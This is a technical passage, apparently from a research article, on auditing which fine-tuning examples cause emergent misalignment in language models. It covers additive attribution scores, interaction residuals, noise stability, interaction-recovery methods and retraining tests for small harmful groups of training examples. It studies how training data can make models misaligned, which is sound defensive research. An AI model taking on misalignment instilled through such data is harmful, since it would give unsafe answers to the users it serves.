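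*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that format also affects misalignment, which was 52.5% lower on average when the same content was presented as code instead of advice. Models were also more misaligned on prompts whose internal representations lay closer to the average of the training data, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. This correlation compares prompts put to one fine-tuned model, not models trained on different subsets, so it doesn't show that harm builds up from small nudges by individual examples, even though an average is an additive summary of a dataset.

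Differences in response length can create an apparent threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that they explained most of an effect in which a few aligned examples seemed to undo misalignment almost immediately. It also found no reproducible phase transition in the models' internal representations that predicted the onset of misalignment.

How much the model learns from each subset is another confounder. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment usually rose logarithmically as training loss fell. Smaller subsets get fewer updates, as in the bad-advice experiments, so an auditor should compare subsets at equal training loss as well as at equal numbers of passes.

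Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, offer a way to check for a threshold in how behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers, varying the training-set size, learning rate and other settings. They then converted each rate of the behaviour to a probit, the point on a standard normal curve below which that share of the distribution lies. On this scale, which is similar to log-odds, the relationship between the rates inside and outside the training topic was close to linear. If the effects of examples add up on this scale within the topic, a linear relationship means they also add up outside it, because a linear function of a sum is itself a sum plus a constant.

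The line doesn't show that the effects within the topic are additive, and it comes from visibly bad training data. When the researchers predicted the unsafe rates of a model they had left out of the fit, the median R² was only 0.67. For a dataset of harmless facts, an auditor could train on subsets of increasing size and plot how often the model answers as the persona against how often it gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. If persona answers rose steadily but harmful answers jumped suddenly, that would point to a threshold in how the persona spreads, which a count of learned facts would miss.

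## Measuring what additive scores leave out

An auditor can test how far a particular dataset departs from additivity instead of inferring it from published cases. The departure is measured by the interaction residual, the part of the variation in v across training sets that the best additive model cannot predict. Four checks give information about this residual, ranging from one that needs no retraining to one that can take thousands of fine-tuning runs.

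### Adding up the scores

The easiest check compares the sum of all the scores with the total change in behaviour, v(N) − v(∅). A match proves little, because many methods guarantee one. Pelegrina and colleagues constrain their k-additive fit so that the scores have this sum. Averaging over random orders also guarantees a match, because the changes along each order add up to v(N) − v(∅). In the earlier example where a and b do harm only together, the incomplete fit gave a, b and c scores of 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125. These add up to the correct total of 1, even though c is harmless and should score 0.

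An auditor learns more from a mismatch between the sum of the scores and the total harm if the method doesn't force the two to be equal. Leave-one-out effects, for example, sum to the total in any additive game, but their sum can be far from it when examples interact. Influence scores are an exception. Their sum is close to zero at a minimum of the training loss, whatever the harm, so a mismatch is not evidence of interactions.

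### Removing and adding whole groups

For a few more runs, the auditor can choose a group R, fine-tune one model without it and another on R alone. In an additive game, the harm that disappears when R is removed equals the harm that R causes by itself, and both equal the sum of its members' scores. The difference between the two measured effects is

$$D(R)=\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus R)\bigr]-\bigl[v(R)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]=\sum_{S\cap R\ne\varnothing,\;S\not\subseteq R}m(S)$$

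The sum covers every interaction between members of R and examples outside it. D(R) is 1 for any split of the ten examples when all are needed, and −1 when any one is enough, so it distinguishes two games with identical Shapley values. It is no harder to measure than a pair's Möbius coefficient, since both combine only four values of v.

A D(R) of zero is harder to interpret. When any five of the ten examples are enough, D(R) is −1 if R has exactly five members and 0 otherwise. When any two of three examples are enough, D(R) is 0 for every R. The auditor would still notice a problem in the second game from the scores, because each example has a Shapley value of 1/3 but no effect when it alone is removed or used. Auditors would therefore benefit from comparing the two measured effects with the summed scores as well as with each other.

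Random groups are an easier test than the groups of similar examples that Heo and colleagues used, because a random group rarely contains most of the examples that act together.

Heidari and colleagues ran a group test on a version of their arithmetic task with 24 groups of training examples. They fitted several models of v to random subsets that included each group with probability one half. They then removed all three groups that teach one relation and compared the change in the log-probability of the correct answer with the change each model predicted. One of the models was a tensor train, which multiplies small matrices and can represent interactions of any order with few parameters.

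| Model of v | Unexplained variation, 512 subsets | Unexplained variation, 1,024 subsets | Group-removal error, 512 subsets | Group-removal error, 1,024 subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 69% | 67% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| All pairs | 47% | 35% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Selected terms up to triples | 64% | 27% | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| Tensor train | 19% | 7% | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Doubling the number of subsets made the model with selected triples far better at predicting new random subsets, but worse at predicting the removal of a group. Removing three groups leaves 21 of the 24, and only about one random subset in 7,200 is that large, so the model had almost no data on the subsets for which an auditor would want to use it.

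### Raising the order of the fit

An auditor who has measured v on a sample of coalitions can fit models with k = 1, 2 and 3 to the same sample without further training. Pelegrina and colleagues suggest looking for an "elbow", the order beyond which the fit barely improves. A higher k adds free coefficients, so it always fits the sampled coalitions at least as well. Measuring the fit on coalitions kept out of the regression is therefore safer.

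The elbow is easy to see when low-order interactions dominate. In one test, Heidari and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to sort news articles, using ten groups of training data. When they measured half of the 1,024 possible subsets of these groups, an additive model left 48% of the variation unexplained, while a model with interactions up to order two or three left 4%.

The next table shows the share of variation that each order explains in the four ten-example games when the auditor measures every coalition and weights them equally.

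| Game | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All ten needed | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| Any one enough | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| Any five enough | 64% | 68% | 78% |

In the any-five game, going from k = 1 to k = 2 adds only 4 points, which looks like an elbow at k = 1. An auditor who stopped there would conclude that the game is mostly additive with some noise, when it is a hard threshold of order ten.

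A flat curve can also result from too few training runs. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 88 different combinations of ten small groups of documents about sport and music. The curve was flat: on held-out combinations, the additive model explained 57.9% of the variation and the pairwise model 56.5%. But a tensor model that can represent higher-order interactions explained 66.8%, and an ensemble of such models explained 73.4%. Pair interactions were evidently present too, because pairwise models in a separate analysis recovered four of the five pairs that the researchers expected to be strongest. A pairwise model of ten groups has 56 coefficients, which is a lot to estimate from fewer than 88 observations.

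These percentages varied by 5 to 11 points between random splits of the same data, so the tensor model's lead is only suggestive. The 42% that the additive model misses includes fitting error and differences between training runs as well as any interactions.

### Estimating the residual from overlapping training sets

Saunshi and colleagues found a way to estimate the interaction residual without fitting an additive model at all. They write v as a sum of uncorrelated terms, one for each subset of examples, and let B_j be the total squared size of the terms of order j. The terms differ from Möbius coefficients, but a k-additive game still has none above order k. B₀ is the squared average of v, B₁ is the part that an additive model captures, and the rest, B_{≥2}, is the interaction residual. The procedure is:

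1. Draw a training set by including each example with probability p.
2. Draw a partner set. For each example, copy its status from the first set with probability ρ, and otherwise redraw it with probability p.
3. Fine-tune a model on each set and multiply the two outcomes.
4. Average the product over many pairs to estimate h(ρ), which Saunshi and colleagues call the noise stability.
5. Repeat for several values of ρ, including ρ = 1, where the two sets are identical.
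6. Fit a quadratic in ρ with non-negative coefficients. Its constant and linear coefficients estimate B₀ and B₁, and subtracting both from h(1) leaves the residual.

This works because a term of order j contributes to the product only through the overlap in all j of its examples, and each example supplies a factor of ρ:

$$h(\rho)=\sum_{j\ge 0}B_j\,\rho^{\,j}$$

High-order terms therefore fade fastest as the overlap shrinks. Even a single value of ρ gives a bound. With h̄(ρ) = h(ρ)/h(1),

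$$\frac{B_{\ge2}}{h(1)}\;\le\;\frac{1-\bar h(\rho)}{1-\rho^2}$$

The bound can be very loose. For a purely additive game whose average is zero, h̄(ρ) equals ρ and the bound is 1/(1 + ρ), or 91% at ρ = 0.1, even though the true residual is zero. Fitting the curve at several values of ρ avoids this.

The denominator h(1) also includes the squared average of v, which can make a bad additive fit look good. If v averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and all the variation comes from interactions, the normalised residual is only 1/26, or about 4%. An auditor should subtract the average first. h̄(ρ) then becomes c(ρ), the correlation between the two outcomes, and in an additive game this correlation is simply ρ. Any shortfall bounds the residual's share of the variance from both sides:

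$$1-\frac{c(\rho)}{\rho}\;\le\;\frac{B_{\ge2}}{\mathrm{Var}(v)}\;\le\;\frac{1-c(\rho)/\rho}{1-\rho}$$

In the any-five game with p = 1/2, pairs with ρ = 0.5 have a correlation of 0.347. This puts the residual between 31% and 61%, and its true value is 36%.

Saunshi and colleagues prove that estimating B_{≥2} to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ training runs, with ρ set to about √ε. This number doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, whereas fitting the additive model by ordinary regression can take on the order of n/ε² runs for n examples. That is an advantage for a dataset of 5,900 examples, but the number of runs is still large. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they trained 12,000 models for each value of ρ, using 600 pairs of subsets and ten seeds per subset. Each model took about 30 seconds to train. If a fine-tuning run took ten minutes, 12,000 of them would take 2,000 hours.

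The 2022 results were encouraging for small image classifiers. Almost half of 1,000 test images had a normalised residual below 0.1. But the denominator includes B₀, so the published figures don't establish that an additive model explains 90% of the variation for those images. The denominator may also partly explain why the fit was worst near the decision boundary, where the margin averages about zero and B₀ adds little.

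Random seeds can also inflate the residual. If the auditor estimates h(1) by squaring the outcome of one run, the variance between seeds goes into the total and looks like interaction. Multiplying the outcomes of two runs on the same subset with different seeds removes this bias. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) found that the variance between seeds was 3.43 times the variance between subsets for a CIFAR-10 classifier, 0.39 times for GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, and 0.19 times for a BERT model on a question-answering task. With one run per subset, even a perfect model of the average outcome would leave 77%, 28% and 16% of the variation unexplained, respectively.

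### The linear datamodeling score

Attribution papers more often report the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests a set of scores instead of measuring the residual. Researchers train models on random training subsets of a fixed size and average each subset's outcomes over seeds. The prediction for each subset is the sum of its members' attribution scores. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between predictions and outcomes, averaged over test questions. A common design uses 100 subsets, each containing half the data, as in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) and, for fine-tuning a small language model, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025).

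*RL-IF* (2026), a paper on attribution in reinforcement learning, notes that the LDS assumes influence is approximately additive. Heidari and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. Suppose an outcome requires one example from {a, b} and one from {c, d}. Each example has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the predicted sum is 1/2 for every pair, although only four of the six pairs produce the outcome. Because the predictions are all equal, their correlation with the actual outcomes is undefined, even though the Shapley values are exact.

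The same loss appears in trained models. On an eight-group version of the arithmetic task, a non-linear model's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the outcomes. Summing that model's Shapley values gave 0.39, little better than the 0.34 of an additive fit. A low LDS may therefore mean that no additive score could do well on the dataset.

A low linear datamodeling score (LDS) may also mean that the outcomes are noisy. Vary and colleagues show that if the noise variance is λ times the signal variance, the noise left after averaging R seeds multiplies the Pearson correlation by 1/√(1 + λ/R). With the usual five seeds, perfect predictions would reach a correlation of only 0.77 on their CIFAR-10 task, but 0.96 on their GPT-2 task. Estimating the noise from as few as two seeds per subset and correcting for it reproduced the five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer training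 runs.

Even this requires too much retraining for the largest models. *LoRIF* proposes a substitute, the tail-patch score, which evaluates only the highest-ranked examples. The score was positively correlated with the LDS across almost all the attribution methods tested, but it cannot reveal a group whose members all rank low.

### How a good average hides a rare interaction

The LDS, the fits and the noise-stability estimate all average over random subsets, which may almost never contain all of a particular group. Suppose ten of the 5,900 career-advice examples add 40 points of harm only when all ten are present. A random half of the data contains all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,024.

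Suppose also that the remaining examples have additive effects, which give the harm a standard deviation of 5 points across half-size subsets, or a variance of 25. The group adds a variance of only 40² × (1/1,024) × (1,023/1,024), or about 1.6. An additive model therefore explains 94% of the variation but misses the group's 40-point effect on the model under audit, which was trained on all ten examples.

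With 100 subsets, there is a 91% chance that none of them contains the whole group, in which case the additive model appears perfect. If one subset does contain it, even moving that subset from the bottom of the ranking to the top lowers a perfect rank correlation only to 0.94.

When the subsets keep 90% of the data instead, the full group appears with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so roughly 35 of the 100 subsets contain it. The variance from the group rises to about 363, while the variance from the other examples falls to 9. The best additive model now explains only about 60% of the variation, so the auditor can see that it is missing something.

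However, larger subsets make redundancy harder to see. If any one of the ten examples is enough to cause the harm, it disappears only when all ten are absent. That happens in 35% of subsets that keep 10% of the data, one in 1,024 that keep half, and one in ten billion that keep 90%.

A lemma from Saunshi and colleagues bounds the average error of the additive prediction. When the auditor deletes a group I from a random subset, the error is at most (1 − p)^(−|I|/2) times the square root of B_{≥2}. When the auditor adds the group, the factor is p^(−|I|/2). For ten examples and p = 1/2, both factors are 32. In the 40-point example, the square root of the residual is 1.24 points, so the bound for adding the group is 39.8 points, and the actual error is 39.6. At p = 0.9, the factor for adding a group falls to 1.7, but the factor for deleting one rises to 100,000. A small residual at p = 0.9 is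 therefore good evidence against a hidden group of ten examples that must all be present to cause harm, but almost no evidence against ten interchangeable examples. To test for those, the auditor would have to repeat the estimate on much smaller subsets.

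## Searching for the responsible group and confirming it by retraining

A large interaction residual shows that additive scores leave something out, but it doesn't identify which training examples act together. Trying every combination is impossible because a dataset of 5,900 examples has about 17.4 million pairs, 34 billion triples and 10³¹ sets of ten. At ten minutes per fine-tuning run, testing each pair once would take one machine about 330 years. The auditor has to shrink the search, either by testing many examples at once or by assuming that few interactions matter, and then retrain to check whether the suspected group is responsible.

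### Attributing harm to clusters

Twenty clusters of examples have only 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Group Data Attribution* that leaving out one group at a time takes one model per group plus one for the full dataset, so 20 clusters need 21 training conditions instead of 5,901. They also adapted influence functions and similar methods to groups, which made them up to 10 to 50 times faster. But a group's influence score is still the sum of its members' scores, so the faster version misses the same interactions, which retraining without the whole cluster does capture.

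*GUDA* (2026) avoids even the 21 retraining conditions by using unlearning, which alters a trained model to resemble one that never saw a given group. It studies image generators, with groups such as images in one artistic style. An auditor could screen clusters with unlearning and retrain only for the suspicious ones.

The clusters could come from the topic of the text, from gradients, or from the activation directions that *Concept Influence* uses. Obvious labels may not match what causes the harm. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate each piece of bad advice on five properties, including how wrong, subtle and confident it was. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with the influence scores, but choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence.

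Clustering similar examples suits redundant data, because near-copies land in the same cluster and the auditor removes them together. Examples that do harm only in combination may look nothing alike, so clustering can scatter them. Suppose ten of the 20 clusters each contain one member of a harmful group of ten:

- If all ten members are needed, removing any one of those clusters ends the harm.
- If any one is enough, removing a cluster changes nothing, but training on one of those clusters with benign data produces the harm.
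- If any five are enough, both tests find nothing. The harm survives until six of the clusters are gone and doesn't appear until five are present.

To catch the last case, the auditor has to train on random combinations of clusters, such as half of them at a time.

### Choosing how much data to keep

The same approach works on single examples. The auditor trains models on random subsets and compares the average harm with and without each example. The resulting scores are additive, but they can expose a high-order group if the subsets are the right size.

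Suppose, as in the earlier example, that ten of the 5,900 examples together add 40 points of harm, and that the additive effects of the others have a standard deviation of 5 points across half-size subsets. The next table shows roughly how many runs it takes for each of the ten to score four standard errors above zero, which hardly any of the other 5,890 would do by chance. These estimates don't account for differences between seeds.

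| Share of data kept | All ten needed | Any one enough | Any five enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10¹⁸ | 280 | 23,000 |
| 50% | 280,000 | 280,000 | 260 |
| 90% | 280 | 10¹⁸ | 1.5 million |

Three hundred runs at each of the three rates, 900 in total, would probably find any of these groups. Leave-one-out scoring needs 5,901 runs and finds only the first kind of group.

Larger groups need more extreme sampling rates. If harm required all fifty examples in a group, only 0.5% of subsets that keep 90% of the data would contain them all, compared with 36% of subsets that keep 98%. When subsets keep only 10% of the data, the model gets less training, so the auditor would have to repeat examples or add benign ones to compensate.

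### Recovering interactions from random subsets

These averages show which examples belong to a group, but not how the members combine. Some methods estimate the interactions themselves, on the assumption that only a few are large. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, developed one for explaining a language model's response to a prompt. The players are words or sentences, and a coalition is the prompt with the others masked. The method writes the value function as a sum of Fourier terms:

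$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

The coefficient F(T) is large when v depends strongly on whether S contains an odd or an even number of T's members. It averages over coalitions of every size, whereas the Möbius coefficient of T uses only the subsets of T. SPEX finds the large terms in three steps:

1. Choose masks that collapse the 2ⁿ terms into a few hundred sums. If few terms are large, many of these sums contain only one of them.
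2. Change the masks by switching selected players in or out. A term changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of its members, so the pattern of sign changes identifies them. An error-correcting code determines which players to switch, which makes the result less sensitive to noise.
3. Subtract the terms found so far and look for others in what is left.

SPEX handles about 1,000 players, far more than methods that list every interaction. But with the published settings, it needs about 3,840 × log₂ n masks for n players. With 5,900 training examples as the players, that is about 48,000 masks, and each would require a fine-tuning run instead of a quick call to a finished model.

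*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of measurements by about a factor of ten. It samples coalitions at random and fits gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. It then converts the trees into Fourier terms, keeps the largest (about 200 in the paper's tests), and re-estimates them by regression if that improves the fit.

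This works because interactions among language models' inputs tend to be hierarchical. In tests, when a set of players had a large Fourier term, more than 80% of the sets formed by removing one player also had large terms. Decision trees suit this pattern because they add one player at a time.

### The CIFAR-10 case study

Butler and colleagues also applied the method to training data, using the 300,000 image classifiers from *Datamodels*, each trained on a random half of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. For 60 test images, they looked for sets of training images that jointly affected the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class.

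The redundant sets mostly contained training images that resembled both each other and the test image. The synergistic sets often combined images from different classes, which seem to jointly shape the boundary between those classes. Heo and colleagues derived the same pattern for pairs in logistic regression.

The case study shows that interactions among individual training examples can be seen in real data, but it is weaker evidence about any particular set. Butler and colleagues classify sets by the sign of their Möbius coefficients, which they warn is a heuristic. One pair they classify as synergistic, for a picture of a frog, consists of redundant bird images. They illustrate the sets but report no retraining without them. The study also used 300,000 models that were already available, and an auditor could not train that many language models.

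### Interactions with no lower-order trace

Butler and colleagues report that boosted trees do poorly when interactions are sparse but not hierarchical. In their simulation, the value function had ten Fourier terms, each for a random set of five players, and no terms for smaller sets. The fitting algorithm chooses each split by checking whether a single player changes the value on average. If harm appears when exactly one of two training examples is present, it appears in half of all subsets with the first example and half of those without it, so splitting on either example alone does not improve the fit.

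Pure cases like this are probably rare in fine-tuning. A group whose members are all needed has nonzero Fourier coefficients, even though its lower-order Möbius coefficients are zero, but the Fourier coefficients shrink quickly as the group grows. If t examples are all needed for one unit of harm, every subset of them has a Fourier coefficient of 1/2ᵗ in absolute value. This is 1/8 for a group of three, which trees could find easily, but 1/1,024 for a group of ten. With 40 points of harm, each term for the group of ten would be about 0.04 points. ProxySPEX uses half-size subsets, so it has the difficulty shown in the middle row of the last table, and the groups that low-order scores miss most completely are also the hardest for it to find.

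### Later proxy methods

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also fit boosted trees to sampled coalitions. Their method, ProxySHAP, computes the interactions directly from the trees, which is much faster than computing them through Fourier terms. It can then use the trees' remaining errors to estimate what they missed. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX, although the players were features, words or image patches, not training examples.

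Thies and colleagues recommend correcting for the trees' errors mainly in games with fewer than 30 players, because the correction's variance can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of coalitions, for interactions of order k among n players. For triples, n² is about 35 million with 5,900 examples but 400 with 20 clusters. Without the correction, an interaction is exactly zero unless all its players appear on one path through a tree, so a zero may only mean that the trees never split on those players together.

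Heidari and colleagues use tensor models, and instead assume that v is a sum of a few products. If xᵢ is 1 when example i is present and 0 when it is absent, the all-needed game is the single product x₁x₂…x₁₀, and the any-one game is 1 minus the product of the ten factors (1 − xᵢ). The any-five game needs at most 11 products.

They tested this on a 12-group version of their arithmetic task, in which a useful triple has one group for each of three relations. As the number of observed subsets grew, the tensor train became much better than models limited to pairs or triples at ranking these triples above others. But even with a compact formula, the model has little data from which to learn the product if almost none of the training subsets contain the whole group.

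### Selecting the most influential subset

Statisticians have studied the related problem of finding the k examples whose joint removal changes a result most. The usual shortcut is to score every example and take the top k. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that this discards all interactions between examples.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that it can fail even in linear regression with exact leave-one-out effects. One cause is amplification. If there are c copies of an example, each with leverage h (a measure from 0 to 1 of how strongly an example pulls the fitted line towards itself), then

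$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all }c\text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one}}=\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

With ten copies and h = 0.09, removing all ten has 91 times the effect of removing one, so an example with little influence on its own can belong to a very influential cluster. Effects can also cancel, so that removing two examples has less effect than removing just one of them.

An adaptive search refits the model after each removal and scores the remaining examples again. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, it consistently found more influential subsets than the one-pass ranking, including for a small neural network. But it never restores an example it has removed, so it fails to find the best group if that group doesn't include the most influential single example. It also can't tell which example to remove when every leave-one-out effect is zero. This is the case in the any-one game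 until nine of the ten examples are gone, and in the any-five game until five are gone, so the search would have to remove those examples by luck.

Exact solutions exist for special cases. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, study the slope in a regression with one variable of interest. Let xᵢ be example i's value of that variable and rᵢ its residual, after adjusting for any other variables. Removing S lowers the slope by exactly

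$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S}x_i r_i}{\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2}$$

The ratio of the two sums isn't additive, even though each sum is. The algorithm starts with a guess η for the largest possible reduction, selects the k examples with the highest values of xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ², and replaces η with the reduction that this set produces. It repeats the last two steps until the set stops changing, at which point the set is guaranteed to give the largest reduction. This takes a few passes through the data, whereas checking every set of ten among 100 examples would take about 200 days at a microsecond each. But the harm from a fine-tuned language model is not a ratio of two sums, so Konrad and Kuschnig's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

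Two other papers address parts of the auditor's problem. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) looks for the smallest set whose removal would flip a prediction, by starting with the whole training set and shrinking it. It estimates a set's effect by adding up the effects of its individual examples, so it can badly misjudge redundant data. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) splits a group into components and adjusts their weights jointly to correct the additive estimate, but someone has to specify the group first.

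### Searching by halving

If adding examples never reduces the harm, and the harm jumps well above the noise once a group is complete, the auditor can find a responsible group without estimating any scores:

1. Put the examples in random order.
2. Find the shortest opening stretch of that order that causes the harm together with any members already found. Halving the range each time takes at most 13 training conditions for 5,900 examples.
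3. Keep the last example in the stretch as a member, because the harm is absent without it. Discard everything after it.
4. Repeat with the rest of the stretch until the members found cause the harm alone.

For a group of ten examples that are all needed, the search takes at most about 140 conditions, including a check after each new member. It finds five members of the any-five group in about 70 conditions, and one member of the any-one group in about 14. If the harm jumps by 40 points and the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points, one run per condition is usually enough.

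The shorter stretches need added benign examples to keep the length of training constant, but these examples can hide the harm, as they did in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* when 5% of the data was bad.

Repeating the search with new random orders tests whether the harm depends on a specific group. If the search finds the same ten examples each time, the harm depends on those ten. If it finds a different group each time, as it probably would with the career-advice data, most of the harm does not depend on any small, specific group.

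### Confirming a candidate group

A group that comes out of a search of thousands of examples may owe part of its apparent effect to luck. An auditor who tests all 190 pairs of 20 clusters should expect about nine to exceed two standard errors by chance. The confirmation therefore needs new seeds, and ideally new test prompts, in four kinds of experiment:

- Remove the group and retrain on everything else. This tests whether the group is necessary in the original dataset.
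- Train on the group plus benign data. This tests whether it is sufficient without the other suspect examples.
- Replace the group with matched controls, which are benign examples of the same task, format and length. This keeps the amount of training constant. Removing equally large groups of other bad examples shows whether the chosen one is special.
- Test random parts of the group, with controls in place of the missing members.

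If removal and replacement have different effects, the amount of training may matter, or the benign controls may be suppressing misalignment.

Tests of the parts show how the members combine. For a group of ten in otherwise benign data, the four ten-example games predict these shares of the full harm:

| Game | 1 member kept | 4 kept | 6 kept | 9 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10% | 40% | 60% | 90% |
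| All ten needed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Any one enough | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Any five enough | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The auditor should test several subsets of each size. If some subsets of six examples cause the harm and others don't, the examples are not interchangeable, and the group may consist of a few necessary examples and some that have no effect. The auditor should also look at individual runs, because averaging over seeds can make a threshold look like a linear increase.

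### When several groups are redundant

Suppose clusters A, B and C each cause 40 points of harm alone, and all three together also cause 40. Removing any one cluster changes nothing because the other two remain. An auditor who tested removals one at a time would therefore clear all three, although together they cause all the harm. The group-removal test by Heidari and colleagues avoids this problem by deleting all three at once.

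The insertion test detects the problem, since training on A with benign data produces the full 40 points. When a group can cause the harm alone but removing it makes no difference, other examples can usually take its place. The auditor should then leave A out and search the remaining data again, removing each group found until the harm ends. In this example that takes three rounds.

If removing a group ends the harm, but training on the group with benign data produces none, then the group causes harm only in combination with other examples in the dataset. The auditor can look for those examples by adding other clusters to the group until the harm appears.

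### The cost of measuring an interaction

Measuring the joint interaction of t groups takes 2ᵗ training conditions, one for each combination. With a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 3 points and 12 runs per condition, the earlier formula for a Möbius coefficient's standard error gives:

| Groups | Training conditions | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 48 | 1.7 points |
| 3 | 8 | 96 | 2.4 points |
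| 5 | 32 | 384 | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 1,024 | 12,288 | 27.7 points |

Testing five groups takes eight times as many runs as testing two, and the result is almost three times less precise. Matching the precision of the two-group test would take 96 runs per condition, or 3,072 in total.

The five-way interaction is seldom the best thing to measure. The same 384 runs estimate each group's average effect, over all combinations of the other four, with a standard error of 0.3 points. An auditor who suspects that all five groups are needed can test that directly by training on all five, then leaving out each in turn. These six conditions take 72 runs, and each comparison has a standard error of 1.2 points. If every omission returns the harm to its baseline, and adding groups never reduces the harm, then no smaller combination can cause it and the other 26 conditions are unnecessary.

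To test whether any one group is enough to cause the harm, the auditor can train on no groups, on each group alone and on all five, which takes seven conditions and 84 runs. Both shortcuts assume that adding groups never reduces harm. A corrective group, like example d in the five-example dataset, would violate that assumption, so it is worth using a few runs to test combinations in between.

### What an audit report should state

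Readers can't judge a list of blamed examples without knowing which interactions the method could have detected. The report should therefore give:

- The value function: the behaviour, its scale, the test prompts, the baseline, the number of seeds, and whether smaller training sets had repeated or replacement examples.
- The order: what counted as a player, the highest order of interaction the scores keep, and whether the method deleted higher-order terms or fitted a low-order game.
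- The expansion point: whether the scores describe changes from the empty set, the full dataset, a training checkpoint or random subsets, and the size of any subsets.
- The residual: how much variation the best additive model left unexplained, at which subset sizes, and how much of it was noise between seeds.
- The groups tested: how the auditor found each one, and its removal, insertion and replacement effects, with standard errors and the results for controls.
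- The groups not tested: which sizes and combinations the search could not have found, and the smallest effect it could have detected. An auditor who removes each of 20 clusters and every pair of them has tried 210 of about a million possible combinations, and could still miss a harm that persists until six clusters are gone.
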